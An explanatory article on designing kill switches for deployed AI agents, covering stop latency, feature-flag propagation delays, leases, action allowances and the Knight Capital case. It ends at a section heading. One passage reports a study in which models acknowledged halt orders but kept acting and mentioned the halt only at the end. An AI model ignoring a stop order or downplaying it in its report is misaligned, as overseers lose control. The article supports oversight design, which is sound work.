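# Kill switches for deployed AI agents that are read before each action

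## What a kill switch for a deployed AI agent is

A kill switch for an AI agent is a setting outside the agent that, once thrown, makes the agent's further actions fail. An agent here is software in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, often many in a row without a person approving each one. An action is a step with an effect outside the agent, such as a payment, an e-mail or a database write. Throwing the switch is called a stop order, and either a person or an automatic rule can issue one.

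The idea of a kill switch comes from machinery. *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Hall, September 2026) quotes Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, who said that a factory has one big switch for all its machines, while for AI in general the switch is "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality." Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation told Hall that a cutoff is "probably technically trivial" where one company controls the machines, because someone can unplug a cable. But a company that deploys an agent usually wants to stop that one agent within seconds and keep everything else running. Some US lawmakers want to require kill switches for AI.

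### The agent loop

The model inside an agent cannot send an e-mail or move money. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it, "The model never runs anything on its own." It produces a request, and ordinary software does the rest, in a loop:

1. The software sends the model the task and a list of the tools it may ask for.
2. The model replies with a tool call, which is the name of a tool and the details to use, for example "refund" with an order number and an amount.
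3. The software runs the tool.
4. The software adds the result to the conversation and sends all of it back to the model.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model replies without a tool call.

Engineers call the software around the model the harness. Bolin (2026) describes the same loop in OpenAI's coding agent in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, and notes that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, which is the period between a user's message and the final answer. All of these calls can run without a person looking at them.

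A kill switch can act between steps 2 and 3, when the model has output a refund request but no money has moved. A component that checks the switch at that point and can refuse the action is called an enforcement point. The harness is an obvious place for one, except for tools that Anthropic runs on its own servers, such as web search and code execution. According to Anthropic's documentation, those calls have normally finished before the customer's software is notified of them, so a check in the customer's harness comes too late.

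Agents need a kill switch more than chatbots do because their mistakes accumulate. In their survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) observe that a small error early in a run can cascade into high-impact actions, and that people now often supervise agents only occasionally.

A fictitious company has a support agent that reads complaints and pays refunds. Twenty copies of the agent, called workers, run at the same time. Each worker issues one refund every 2 seconds, and the average refund is $40, so together they pay 10 refunds, or $400, every second. Somebody pastes a wrong sentence into the refund policy that the agent consults, and the agent starts to approve every claim. Nothing crashes, and the payment provider pays each refund because the request is correctly formatted and has a valid password.

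### Deployment, configuration and feature flags

To stop the refunds, the company has to change how a running program behaves. The slow way is to deploy a new version, which requires engineers to edit the code, build it, test it, copy it to the servers and restart the program.

Programs also have configuration, which is the set of values that control a program's behavior without being part of its logic, such as the largest refund the agent may pay. A configuration value may be a deploy-time setting, which engineers fix when they build or release the software and can change only with the next release. A line reading "refunds enabled: yes" in a file that ships with the program is a setting of this kind. It is of little use during an incident because changing it takes as long as changing the code.

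A feature flag removes that delay. In the code it is an "if" statement that checks a value stored outside the program, such as in a database, so an operator can change the value while the program runs. The online book chapter *Feature Flags, an Introduction* contrasts this with ordinary "if" statements, which can be changed only by redeploying the program. Its example is a rewritten database query that turns out to be slow and starts to drag the whole database down. Without a flag, going back to the old query means fetching files, starting servers and running tests while the database fails. With a flag around the new query, an operator can turn the flag off and the program goes back to the old query.

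Software teams used flags as kill switches well before there were AI agents. In *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*, Hodgson (2017) describes long-lived "Kill Switches" that let operators shed non-essential functions under heavy load, and mentions an online retailer that could turn off many non-critical parts of its purchasing flow just before a big product launch. Hodgson distinguishes these flags, which must change very fast in an emergency, from flags that only hide unfinished work, which can usually wait for the next release to change.

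Vendors of flag software use the term in the same way. LaunchDarkly describes a kill switch as a permanent flag with two values, for turning off "non-core functionality or third-party tools in an emergency." Spotify's *What is a Kill Switch?*, which documents the company's own flag product, explains that a kill switch uses the same mechanism as any other flag but differs in its purpose, its lifetime and how programmers write the code around it.

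An agent's kill switch can use the same mechanism, but a delay in stopping an agent can do more harm. If a recommendations panel stays on a web page for a minute after the stop order, shoppers see some recommendations, while the refund agent would pay 600 more refunds in that minute. The switch must also be out of the agent's reach. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* calls it "a separate control plane outside the model's reasoning loop", so that the agent cannot ignore or disable it. TechTarget also counts measures other than a flag as kill switches, such as revoking the agent's passwords and keys and isolating it from the company's other systems. These fit the definition because they also make further actions fail.

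### Rollback, timeout, approval and refusal

Several other controls can halt an agent, and product descriptions tend to run them together.

A rollback replaces the current release with an earlier one. LaunchDarkly, which sells an alternative, calls a total rollback "incredibly time-consuming and complicated", and the database example above supports this. Even a fast rollback fixes only faults that the release introduced. The refund agent's fault came from a policy document, so the previous version of the agent would read the same wrong sentence and pay the same refunds.

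A timeout is meant to end work that runs past a preset time limit. It doesn't test whether the work is harmful, so it wouldn't catch a wrong refund, which takes no longer than a correct one. A timeout can also fail to end the work. *Stop Means Stop* (2026), a study of the controls built into agent frameworks (ready-made software for building agents), found cases in which an action took effect after the framework had reported a timeout.

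An approval step holds each action until a person approves it, whereas a kill switch lets actions proceed until a person stops them. Approval suits rare, high-stakes actions. It would be impractical for an agent that issues 10 refunds a second, because a reviewer would have only a tenth of a second for each. A company can use both, for example by requiring approval for refunds above $500 and having a kill switch for all refunds.

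The last of these controls is the model's own refusal to continue when told to stop. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested how reliably models do this. In one experiment, two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, carried out a routine health check on a server, and a notice ordering a halt appeared after their first or second command. Neither model stopped in any of 40 trials. In the 20 trials where the notice appeared in the conversation itself, the models acknowledged it every time but still finished the job, often mentioning the halt only at the end. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials on the same set-up with the notice in the command output.

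Munirathinam then compared asking agents to stop with forcing them to stop, using six models and a simulated task. When compliance was left to the models, they stopped in 28 of 120 trials (23%). Gemini accounted for 20 of those 28, and no other model stopped in more than 5 of its 20 trials. When the harness ended the loop as soon as the halt notice arrived, the agents stopped in all 120 trials and took no further action.

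The second figure shows only that the code worked with six real models, as Munirathinam acknowledges, because a loop that the harness has ended cannot continue. The harness in that test also reacted to a notice inside a tool's output rather than looking up a setting before each action. The first figure is more informative, though several of the models were already old in 2026 and newer ones may comply more often. An operator would have to measure compliance for each model, and again after each upgrade, but a kill switch does not depend on it.

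### Containment

Throwing a kill switch limits further harm but does not undo harm already done. "Containment" here means only limiting further harm, though in AI safety the word often means keeping a system inside a closed test environment. When the company stops its refund agent, the refunds already paid stay paid. Recovering the money is a separate job that requires its own software and letters to customers. Some effects cannot be reversed at all. *The Kill Switch With a Latency Budget Your Incident Never Met* (2026), an engineering essay, gives the example of an agent that sends e-mails, where the damage to a company's reputation cannot be undone.

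Stop latency, the time from the stop order to the last action that still takes effect, therefore measures containment. It excludes harm that the agent did before anyone noticed the fault, and even a perfect switch would not reduce that harm.

### The levels at which an AI system can be stopped

In November 2026, Ji, Feldgoise and colleagues wrote *AI Kill Switches* for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University. The paper describes for policymakers the levels at which an AI system can be stopped. These run from the chips and buildings the system needs, through networks, to the software that lets it act in the digital world. Each level has an owner who is technically able to carry out a shutdown, and who may be neither the developer nor the owner of the AI system. The intervention at each level can be narrow or broad. For example, an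 operator can disconnect one chip or a whole data center, and can block one internet address or cut connections between many.

The refund agent shows how the levels differ:

- **Power and chips.** Disconnecting the data center stops the agent, along with every other program in the building. It may also be slow. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, concluded that US authorities could not lawfully cut an AI system's electricity fast enough, and noted two recent events in which backup power kept data centers running after they lost the grid.
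- **Networks.** Blocking the workers' internet addresses cuts them off from the payment provider, and from everything else they use.
- **Access to the model.** The company that hosts the model can stop answering the workers' requests. They then receive no new tool calls, but a worker that already holds one can still run it.
- **The software that carries out actions.** The harness, or a component behind it, refuses refunds. The agent can go on answering questions about delivery times.

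A kill switch read before each action belongs to the last of these levels. The company that runs the agent normally owns the switch, so it can stop the agent without calling a chip operator or getting a court order. The switch works only within that company's software, so a setting in the refund company's harness would not stop a copy of the agent running on someone else's machines. Ji and colleagues write that a narrow measure such as blocking access can stop a person misusing a commercial AI service, but that an agent that has escaped its environment without the operator's knowledge may require several broad measures at once and coordination among their owners.

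### How often the switch is checked and how current its value is

The requirement for how often the software checks the switch is easy to confuse with the requirement for staleness, which is the age of the value it reads. A design can meet either one and fail the other, as the refund agent shows.

| Design | When a worker checks | How old the value behind a refund can be |
|---|---|---|
| Current value, fetched once per batch of complaints | At the start of the batch | As old as the batch |
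| Deploy-time setting | Before every refund | As old as the release |
| Local copy, renewed every 60 seconds | Before every refund | About 60 seconds |
| Live read | Before every refund | As long as the read takes |

A live read fetches the switch's current value just before an action runs. More often, the application reads a local copy, which can be out of date. *The Kill Switch With a Latency Budget Your Incident Never Met* describes how this happens. The application checks the flag on every request, but it does so through a small library from the flag vendor that fetches a new value only at intervals. The essay puts the usual default at 60 seconds. If a refund worker makes 30 checks in that time and the stop order comes just after a fetch, all 30 checks return the old value and all 30 refunds go out. A reviewer who reads the code sees a check before every payment and may conclude that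 the switch is sound.

Advertised speed can also mislead, because a fast check may read an outdated flag. Spotify states that its flags take 10 to 50 microseconds to evaluate because the program evaluates them itself, without a network call, and that a kill switch therefore works even when Spotify's flag service is unreachable. During such an outage, the check still returns an answer, but it uses the last data the program received. A stop order given during the outage cannot reach the program until the connection returns.

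## Why the switch must be read before each action

A stop order takes effect only when the agent's software next reads the switch. The software can read it when engineers build or deploy the program, when a process (one running copy of a program, such as one refund worker) starts, when a task starts, or just before an action.

### Four moments for reading the switch

If engineers fix the value at build time, the refund worker contains something like this:

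```
REFUNDS_ENABLED = true                    # part of the release

for each complaint in task:
    decision = ask_model(complaint)
    if decision == "refund" and REFUNDS_ENABLED:
        pay_refund(complaint)             # runs for as long as this release does
```

No line fetches a new value, so a stop order has no effect until engineers change the first line and deploy again. Hammant (2019) notes that settings of this kind, also called build flags, go back decades and can leave parts of a program out of the finished file. Leaving out the refund function would be the surest way to prevent refunds, but that also requires a new build.

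Environment variables avoid the rebuild. They are values kept outside the program, which the operating system passes to it at startup. The program usually copies them into memory:

```
refunds_enabled = read_environment("REFUNDS_ENABLED")   # once, at startup

for each task, for each complaint in task:
    decision = ask_model(complaint)
    if decision == "refund" and refunds_enabled:        # the copy from startup
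        pay_refund(complaint)
```

An operator can now change the stored value in seconds, but the running worker keeps its copy and keeps making payments. Hodgson warns that changing such a setting requires at least a restart and probably privileged access to the servers, and that coordinating the change across many processes can become unwieldy.

Kubernetes' *Updating Configuration via a ConfigMap*, a tutorial for a widely used system that runs programs on groups of servers, has the reader start three copies of a small program that prints a stored value, "apples", every ten seconds. When the reader changes the value to "mangoes", the copies go on printing "apples" until the reader has Kubernetes replace them. Before that, any new copy that Kubernetes starts, for example to handle more load, uses the new value while the older ones keep the old one. If the setting were a kill switch, an operator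 who looked at a new copy might conclude that the stop order had worked while older copies were still paying refunds.

According to Anthropic, its coding agent Claude Code reloads most settings during a session but reads some only at the start. One of these sets the oldest version that a company's staff may use. Anthropic says this setting blocks an outdated version from starting but does not end a session that is already running. A company that discovered a dangerous fault in an old version could therefore use the setting to prevent new sessions on that version, but would need another way to end the current ones.

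A program can also read the switch at the start of each task:

```
for each task:
    if read_switch() == "stop": exit
    for each complaint in task:
        decision = ask_model(complaint)
        if decision == "refund":
            pay_refund(complaint)         # ignores a stop order given since the task began
```

Reading the switch once works well for an ordinary web request, which finishes in a fraction of a second. But an agent's task can include hundreds of actions, all of which would rely on that one reading.

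The remaining design moves the check inside the inner loop:

```
for each task, for each complaint in task:
    decision = ask_model(complaint)
    if decision == "refund":
        if read_switch() == "stop": exit
        pay_refund(complaint)
```

The check also has to come after the call to the model, because that call often takes seconds, while reading a switch should take milliseconds. If the worker read the switch before calling the model, the value could be almost 2 seconds old by the time of the payment. If a model asks for several tools in one reply, the software has to read the switch before each of them, not just once per reply. Such requests are common. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that starts three to five other agents, each of which runs three or more tools in parallel.

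### How many refunds each design lets through

If W workers each perform r actions per second, and the last of them reads the new value T seconds after the stop order, then at most W × r × T actions go through after the order. The refund company has 20 workers, each paying one refund every 2 seconds, so at most 20 × 0.5 × T refunds go through, or 10 for every second of delay. With a live read before each action, each worker can have at most one refund that has already passed its check when the stop order comes, so at most W refunds go through, which is 20 here.

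| When a worker reads the switch | Longest delay after the stop order | Refunds, at most | Money, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| At build or deployment | 10 minutes, to redeploy | 6,000 | $240,000 |
| At process start | 2 minutes, to restart | 1,200 | $48,000 |
| At task start | 5 minutes, the length of a task | 3,000 | $120,000 |
| Before each action | One refund per worker | 20 | $800 |

The figures rest on these assumptions:

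- Every refund is $40 and every one is wrong.
- All 20 workers go on paying at full speed until the redeployment, the restart or the longest task is over.
- A worker that has read the stop order pays nothing more, and a restarted worker does not continue its old task under the old setting.
- Each worker pays one refund at a time, and a live read returns the current value without a noticeable delay.
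- With a check at task start, the operator waits for the tasks to finish instead of restarting the workers.

The 10-minute redeployment is plausible. *The Kill Switch With a Latency Budget Your Incident Never Met* puts the time to disable an agent through a code change at minutes to tens of minutes, and its sample instructions for staff allow about 8 minutes. The 2-minute restart and the 5-minute task are only illustrations.

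Actual losses would usually be lower. If the redeployment replaced the workers one by one at even intervals over the 10 minutes, about half of the 6,000 refunds would go out. If the workers had started their 5-minute tasks at random times, they would have two and a half minutes left on average and would issue about 1,500 refunds. With live reads, a worker can still pay only if the stop order arrives between its check and its payment. If that gap lasts a tenth of a second in each 2-second cycle, one worker in 20 is in it at any moment, and the company should expect about one wrong refund after the stop order.

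The bound for live reads does not depend on how fast the workers are or how long their tasks take. If the company doubled the speed of each worker, the other three bounds would double and this one would stay at 20. If tasks took an hour instead of 5 minutes, checking only at the start of each task could let through 36,000 refunds, worth $1.44 million. Live reads require the company's systems to answer ten lookups a second, which is a light load for a database.

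*The Kill Switch With a Latency Budget Your Incident Never Met* also multiplies the rate of damage by the time to containment, but calls the result the incident's minimum cost. The two descriptions are compatible because an incident's total harm also includes the harm done before the stop order.

### Why agents make late readings worse

Ordinary software can also run on an old setting, but agents tend to run for longer. In *Updating AI Agents safely in production*, Van Dongen and Guardiani (2026) write that an agent's run can last weeks when it waits for human approvals or does extensive research. They work for Restate, which sells software for managing such runs, but Anthropic's Claude Code documentation also mentions sessions that people leave open for weeks. For a run that long, checking the switch only at the start of the task is hardly better than using a setting fixed at deployment.

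Restarting an agent may not stop it either. Anthropic's engineers built their research system to resume from where the agent was when an error occurred, because starting again from the beginning is expensive and frustrating for users. Restate's software keeps a journal of steps such as model calls and tool requests, and after a crash it replays the journal and continues from the same point. This can undermine a kill switch. If programmers record the switch check as a step in the journal, the replay returns the answer from before the crash, and a task that began with permission to pay refunds still has it a week later, even if an operator has since revoked it. The check has to run again each time the agent resumes. Zhu and Wang (2026) also point out in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that agents leave behind queued messages, scheduled jobs and delegated tasks that outlive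 the process that launched them.

Agents also act quickly and without pauses. The 20 workers pay 36,000 wrong refunds in an hour, while a human clerk who misread the refund policy might pay a few dozen, and a colleague might ask about them.

A setting fixed at deployment reflects what the company believed about the agent on the day of release, and that belief easily goes out of date. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, argues that important risks of agents emerge during execution and not only during development or deployment, because a series of steps that each look harmless can add up to an unacceptable result. Anthropic reports that its agents behave differently between runs even with identical prompts, and that minor changes to the system can cause large changes in behavior. Tests before release therefore cover only a sample of what an agent may do.

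A cautious company can keep testing a new version in live operation. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a canary trial, in which the new version handles only a fraction of requests, with limits on which tools it can use, how many calls it can make and how long it can run. For agents that can modify records, the paper suggests that it may be more appropriate to require approval or to run the new version without live effects. Such a trial would catch many faults in a new version of the refund agent, but not the wrong sentence in the refund policy if somebody pasted it in a week after the trial ended.

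### Releases that leave old versions running

Even a finished release may not reach every agent. Companies normally replace running software in stages, called a rolling release, so that the service stays available and a fault in the new version affects only part of it. During the changeover, old and new versions run side by side. Anthropic writes that it cannot update every agent at once, because an agent might be at any point in its work when the update arrives. It uses what it calls a rainbow deployment, gradually shifting traffic from old versions to new ones while keeping both running.

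Van Dongen and Guardiani go further and recommend that every run finish on the version it started with. Their example is a fraud-detection agent with a tool that scores payments from 0 to 10. The tool gives a suspicious payment an 8. Before the agent sends this score to the model, engineers deploy a new version in which the scale runs from 0 to 100. The model receives the old score with the new description and treats 8 out of 100 as nearly clean, so the payment goes through without a crash or warning. To prevent this, the platform freezes each version as a complete snapshot of its code, prompts, tools, guardrails and model configuration, and sends only new runs to the latest one.

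That is a good way to update agents, but it means a release can't stop runs that have already started. If "refunds enabled: yes" is part of the snapshot, a run that began on Monday can go on paying refunds after a Tuesday release changes the setting to "no". Van Dongen and Guardiani provide ways around the rule that let an operator cancel a run or move it to another version, for instance when a critical bug causes wrong decisions, but somebody has to plan and carry out these separate operations during the incident. Keeping the switch outside the snapshot is simpler, because every version can then read the same current value before it acts.

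### Knight Capital, August 2012

The best-documented case of a company trying to stop runaway software by changing its code dates from August 1, 2012, when the US broker Knight Capital lost control of the program that sent its orders to the stock exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, describes what happened. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

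The program, SMARS, ran on eight servers and split customers' orders into smaller orders for the exchanges. It still contained code for Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had relied on a counter to stop sending orders once it had filled the customer's request. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program, which left Power Peg with no way to stop, and did not retest it.

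In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program due to start on August 1. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once turned Power Peg on. Starting on July 27, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight had no procedure requiring a second person to check. The flag would now turn on the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

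When the market opened on August 1, orders carrying the flag reached all eight servers. Seven handled them correctly, but the eighth kept sending orders to the exchanges regardless of how many shares it had already traded. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, nearly 1,500 trades a second. Knight eventually lost over $460 million, about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted. It also agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, the SEC announced.

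Knight's staff looked for the cause while the program kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers still had Power Peg, and customer orders with the flag were still coming in, so the flag now activated the faulty function on all eight servers instead of one.

The attempt failed because it depended on a correct diagnosis. The new code was the obvious thing to suspect on its first day of use, and going back to the previous version is a standard response. A switch that made SMARS refuse all orders would have worked whichever code was at fault. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to halt SMARS when it behaved abnormally, and that its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Knight did have an automatic shutdown for certain strategies of one trading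 group when losses passed a limit. The SEC also faulted the firm for lacking controls against erroneous orders immediately before they went to the market, which is where a check before each action would go.

It is less clear how much money a kill switch would have saved. The SEC's order does not break down how much of the 45 minutes Knight spent noticing the fault, understanding it and stopping it, and a switch shortens only the time after somebody decides to stop. Knight was slow to recognize the problem. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 e-mails that described an error as "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up, but their monitoring screen lagged under heavy trading and did not display the firm's limits.

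Reading Knight's flag more often would not have helped either. The flag came with the orders, but its meaning depended on which code a server had. A kill switch needs one meaning across all versions still running, and a company should not reuse an old switch for something else.

SMARS followed fixed rules and contained no AI model, so the case is evidence about stopping fast automated software, not about how agents fail. An agent's fault could be harder to diagnose than Knight's because the same input may not reproduce it. That would make a stop that depends on diagnosis even less reliable.

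### The case for fixed settings, and a live switch that can only stop

Many engineers distrust settings that can change at any moment, for good reason. Hodgson recommends keeping settings in the same version-controlled files as the code wherever possible, so that changes to them go through the same review and automated tests as changes to the program. Engineers can then see what the setting was in any past release and recreate that release exactly. They also have less to test, because the setting stays fixed after release. If a flag can change while the program is running, they have to repeat at least some tests with it on and off. Ten such flags have 1,024 possible combinations, though Hodgson adds that most flags don't interact and that nobody needs to test every combination.

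Fixed settings also prevent accidents and tampering. Kubernetes' *ConfigMaps* describes an option that makes a group of settings unchangeable, partly to protect against accidental updates that could cause outages. A live setting is exposed to anyone who gains access to where the company stores it. An intruder with the password to the refund company's flag dashboard might raise the largest refund the agent may pay from $500 to $50,000. Companies can guard live settings, but they have to set up and maintain each guard. For example, according to Anthropic, Claude Code has a feature that lets companies log changes to its settings files or block unauthorized changes.

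Koch also argues that run-time checks alone usually cannot make an agent with broad access to tools safe, so the company should first limit which tools and passwords the agent has. For example, if a purchasing agent can reach only purchasing systems, run-time checks on what it buys are much easier to write.

Hodgson exempts emergency settings from the advice, and none of this supports a fixed kill switch. Koch reserves run-time controls for cases where software can observe the relevant facts before the action, the rule is clear-cut, and a later review would come too late. A stop order for refunds meets these conditions because the switch is either on or off and refunded money is hard to recover.

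The two approaches also combine well. The release can determine everything the agent is allowed to do, while a live switch can only take permission away:

```
allowed = release_permits(action) and read_switch() != "stop"
```

An action runs only if both conditions hold. The refund limit, the list of tools and the model remain part of the release, so they keep the review and history that Hodgson values. An intruder who takes over the live switch can halt the refunds but cannot raise the limit or give the agent a new tool. The switch requires only a little more testing because it adds one state, in which the agent must refuse every action.

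Claude Code already applies a similar rule to some settings. Normally a company's central settings override those of individual users and projects. But for a few security-sensitive settings, Anthropic's documentation says the stricter value applies regardless of its source, so a project can turn off certain connections to outside services even if the company allows them. This shows that a widely used agent can be built to follow restrictions from a source that isn't allowed to grant it permissions, although these settings are not a kill switch.

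A live switch that can only stop the agent still carries risks. An intruder could use it to shut down the company's refunds, and a faulty value could do the same by accident. Either would delay refunds and annoy customers, which is much less harmful than thousands of wrong payments. If an agent manages hospital supplies, however, an unnecessary stop could be dangerous, and the company would need people ready to take over.

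The company also has to decide how the agent resumes. If an operator can clear the stop order through the live switch, an intruder can do the same during an incident, although the agent would regain only the permissions in its release. Requiring a new, reviewed release before the agent resumes would prevent this, but customers would wait at least another 10 minutes for their refunds after every false alarm.

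## How a stop order reaches running agents

The limit of 20 wrong refunds depends on the agent reading the switch's current value before each action. Feature-flag products usually check a local copy instead, and a stop order has to pass through several other systems before that copy changes.

### The path from the dashboard to a worker

The table shows the path of a stop order from the flag vendor's dashboard to a worker. The delays are typical figures from *The Kill Switch With a Latency Budget Your Incident Never Met*, not measurements.

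| Step | What happens | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| Dashboard | The operator's change reaches the vendor's servers | 0.2 seconds |
| Store and replicas | The main database sends the new value to its copies in other regions | 1 to 3 seconds |
| Content network | Servers near the worker hand out the old value until their copy expires | Up to 30 to 60 seconds |
| Software library | The vendor's code inside the worker asks for a new value at intervals | Up to 60 seconds |
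| Local memory | The worker's check reads the library's copy | Almost none |

A content network is a group of servers in many places that keep copies of data so that nearby users get it quickly.

These delays can add up to about two minutes. Suppose a server in the content network fetches the old value just before the stop order reaches the replica, and keeps it for 60 seconds. Just before that time is up, a worker's library requests an update, receives the old value and keeps it for another 60 seconds. With the other delays, the worker reads the stop order 123 seconds after the operator gave it. If this happened to all 20 workers, they would pay about 1,230 wrong refunds, worth $49,000. With random timing, the average would be about half that.

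Shortening one delay helps little if another stays long. If the company set the library to check every 5 seconds but left the content network's delay at 60 seconds, a stop order could still take up to 68 seconds to reach an agent.

Cloudflare's *How KV works* describes the same behavior in a widely used store with a built-in content network. A change goes to a few central data centers, and Cloudflare does not automatically send it to other locations. The change is usually visible at once where it was made, but can take 60 seconds or more to appear elsewhere. An operator could therefore set the switch to "stop", read that value back and assume that the agents have stopped, while workers on another continent still read the old value.

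Checking the switch before every refund does not help with a store of this kind. According to Cloudflare, changes take longer to appear in locations that have recently read the old value, and a worker that checks constantly keeps its location among them. The store also caches the absence of a record. If a team writes the stop order as a new record, a location where a worker has just looked for it and found nothing may go on returning nothing for the same 60 seconds. Cloudflare (2026) has cut the shortest caching time that customers can choose from 60 seconds to 30, but the default is still 60.

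Some content delivery networks return a cached copy even after it expires. GrowthBook, a feature-flag vendor, uses one that fetches a new copy in the background when a request arrives and the cached copy is more than 30 seconds old. The request that triggers the refresh still gets the old value. If a single worker polled once a minute and nobody else used the same network location, each value would be a minute old on arrival, and the worker would use it for another minute.

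### Polling and push

A library polls when it checks for updates at fixed intervals. *How SDKs Communicate with the Feature Flags Client*, from the software vendor Harness, gives a default polling interval of 60 seconds. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, provides a helper program that runs beside an application and polls for new settings every 45 seconds by default.

Polling needs no extra mechanism to recover from a lost message, because the library soon sends another request. If the AWS program gets no response within 3 seconds, it logs an error and retries after a short delay. The worker keeps using its old copy until a request succeeds.

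With push, also called streaming, the library keeps a connection open and the vendor's server sends a message as soon as a flag changes. Harness puts the delay at a few hundred milliseconds, and GrowthBook at under a second. At 10 refunds a second, that is 3 to 10 wrong refunds instead of up to 600. LaunchDarkly uses push by default and advises against polling except where push is impractical. At Kameleoon, another vendor, polling is the default and push is a premium option. A company therefore has to check its own settings and contract to find out how fast its kill switch is.

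With push, a worker that receives no message can't tell whether the flag is unchanged or the connection has failed. As with Spotify's flags, a program that loses its connection to LaunchDarkly keeps using its local copy, which by default never expires. Harness's library reduces this risk by switching to polling when it detects a problem with the stream, but this doesn't help with problems it fails to detect. A company could also keep polling at long intervals alongside push, so that a missed message would delay the stop order by at most one polling interval.

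### Leases and action allowances

A lease lets a worker act only until a set time, whereas with polling and push the worker continues until it receives a stop order. The worker must keep renewing its permission, so the operator stops it by refusing the next renewal. The worker stores only the time its permission ends. If a renewal message is lost, the worker may pause unnecessarily, but it can't continue on an old permission past that time.

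Metere (2026), in *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents*, tested leases on 16 AI agents that each ran a physics simulation. Four coordinator programs granted the leases, and at least three had to agree on each one. Each agent had a separate supervisor program that renewed the agent's lease by sending regular signed messages, called heartbeats. The supervisor checked the lease ten times a second and paused the agent if the lease had expired.

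Metere then shut down two of the coordinators so that no agent could renew its lease. All 16 agents paused between 7.8 and 7.9 seconds later, when their 10-second leases ran out, and their running simulations paused too. They resumed about 2 seconds after the coordinators restarted. In a separate test with 6-second leases and no AI model, 16 simulation processes paused after 3.23 seconds.

The pauses came before the full 10 or 6 seconds were up because the supervisor counts a lease from when it sent the heartbeat and subtracts a safety margin. The coordinators start counting later, so the agent always stops before its lease expires by their count. These tests simulated a failure of the coordinators, not an operator's stop order, but a refused renewal would let a lease run out in the same way.

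Metere's tests also show why a separate supervisor, rather than the agent loop, should renew each agent's lease. The 16 agents shared one graphics chip for their model, and at the busiest time one request waited 670 seconds for a reply. An agent that could send heartbeats only between replies would have lost a 10-second lease during that wait. Because the supervisors ran separately, every agent kept its lease throughout one complete run.

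An action allowance limits how many actions a worker can take instead of how long it can act. For example, a worker receives permission for 10 refunds and has to ask for more once it has used them. The operator stops it by refusing the next allowance. If the worker's request or the reply gets lost, the worker can't go beyond what it already has. An allowance of one action works like a live read, because the worker has to ask before every refund.

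Allowances have two gaps that leases don't. An allowance doesn't expire unless it has an expiry time. If a worker with an allowance of 10 refunds pays 3 in the evening and then runs out of complaints, it can pay the other 7 the next morning, even if an operator gave a stop order at midnight. Adding an expiry time closes this gap. An allowance also limits the number of actions but not their size. If the agent may pay up to $500 at a time, 10 refunds can cost $5,000, while 10 average refunds would cost $400. The company could set the allowance in dollars instead.

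### Parakhin's bounds on actions after a stop order

*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) gives a formula for each of these methods for the largest number of actions an agent can carry out after its credentials are revoked, where *v* is the rate at which it acts. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that give an agent access to other systems, and the same arithmetic applies to a kill switch. Parakhin then tests each formula in a simulation of one sales agent that performs 100 operations per "tick", the simulation's unit of time, and loses its permission at the start.

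| Method | Actions after revocation, at most | Settings in the simulation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | *v* × network delay | Delay of 5 ticks | 500 |
| Lazy checking | *v* × (network delay + check delay) | Delay of 1 tick, a check every 23 ticks | 2,400 |
| Lease | *v* × lifetime | Lifetime of 60 ticks | 6,000 |
| Allowance of *n* actions | *n* | *n* = 50 | 50 |

The first three formulas multiply speed by delay, like the calculation for the 20 refund workers. Only the limit for an allowance does not depend on speed. Suppose the agent has used *k* of its *n* actions when the operator revokes its permission. However fast it works, it can perform only the remaining *n* − *k* actions, because the operator's system will refuse its request for more.

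The results match the formulas exactly, and all ten runs of each method gave the same number because nothing in this scenario is random. This confirms the arithmetic but provides little evidence about real networks. The 120-fold difference between the lease and the allowance also depends on the chosen settings. By the formula, a lease of half a tick would also have let through 50 operations. Doubling the agent's speed would double the number of operations let through under the lease but leave the allowance's number at 50, a difference that depends less on the settings.

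Parakhin suggests that one tick might stand for 10 milliseconds. The simulated agent would then perform 10,000 operations a second, 20,000 times as many as a refund worker.

Parakhin's result of 2,400 operations for lazy checking is not evidence against live reads. Parakhin calls the method "check-on-use", but the simulated agent checks only every 23 ticks and performs 2,300 operations between checks. An agent with a true live read waits for the answer before each operation, so operations can't pile up between checks. The result is also based on a network delay of 1 tick, although push had a delay of 5. With a delay of 5 ticks, the formula gives 2,800.

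The limit of *n* applies to each credential. If 20 workers each have their own allowance of 10 refunds, together they can issue 200 refunds after a stop order. The company also has to find every credential, since Zhu and Wang warn that revoking one can leave others derived from it valid.

Parakhin's other two scenarios show that the ranking depends on the circumstances. In one, ten payment agents pass permissions down a three-level chain, and each acts every other tick on average. Allowances of 60 let through 32.3 operations on average, slightly more than leases (29.9) and more than twice as many as push (14.9). Leases did well partly because they had only 20 of their 120 ticks left when the revocation came. In the other scenario, software revokes the agents' permissions after they suddenly speed up. Lazy checking let through 10.8 operations, compared with 108 for push, because the agents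 checked every 10 ticks and their next check happened to come soon after the revocation, whereas push took 10 ticks to reach them.

### A measured delay with 5-second polling

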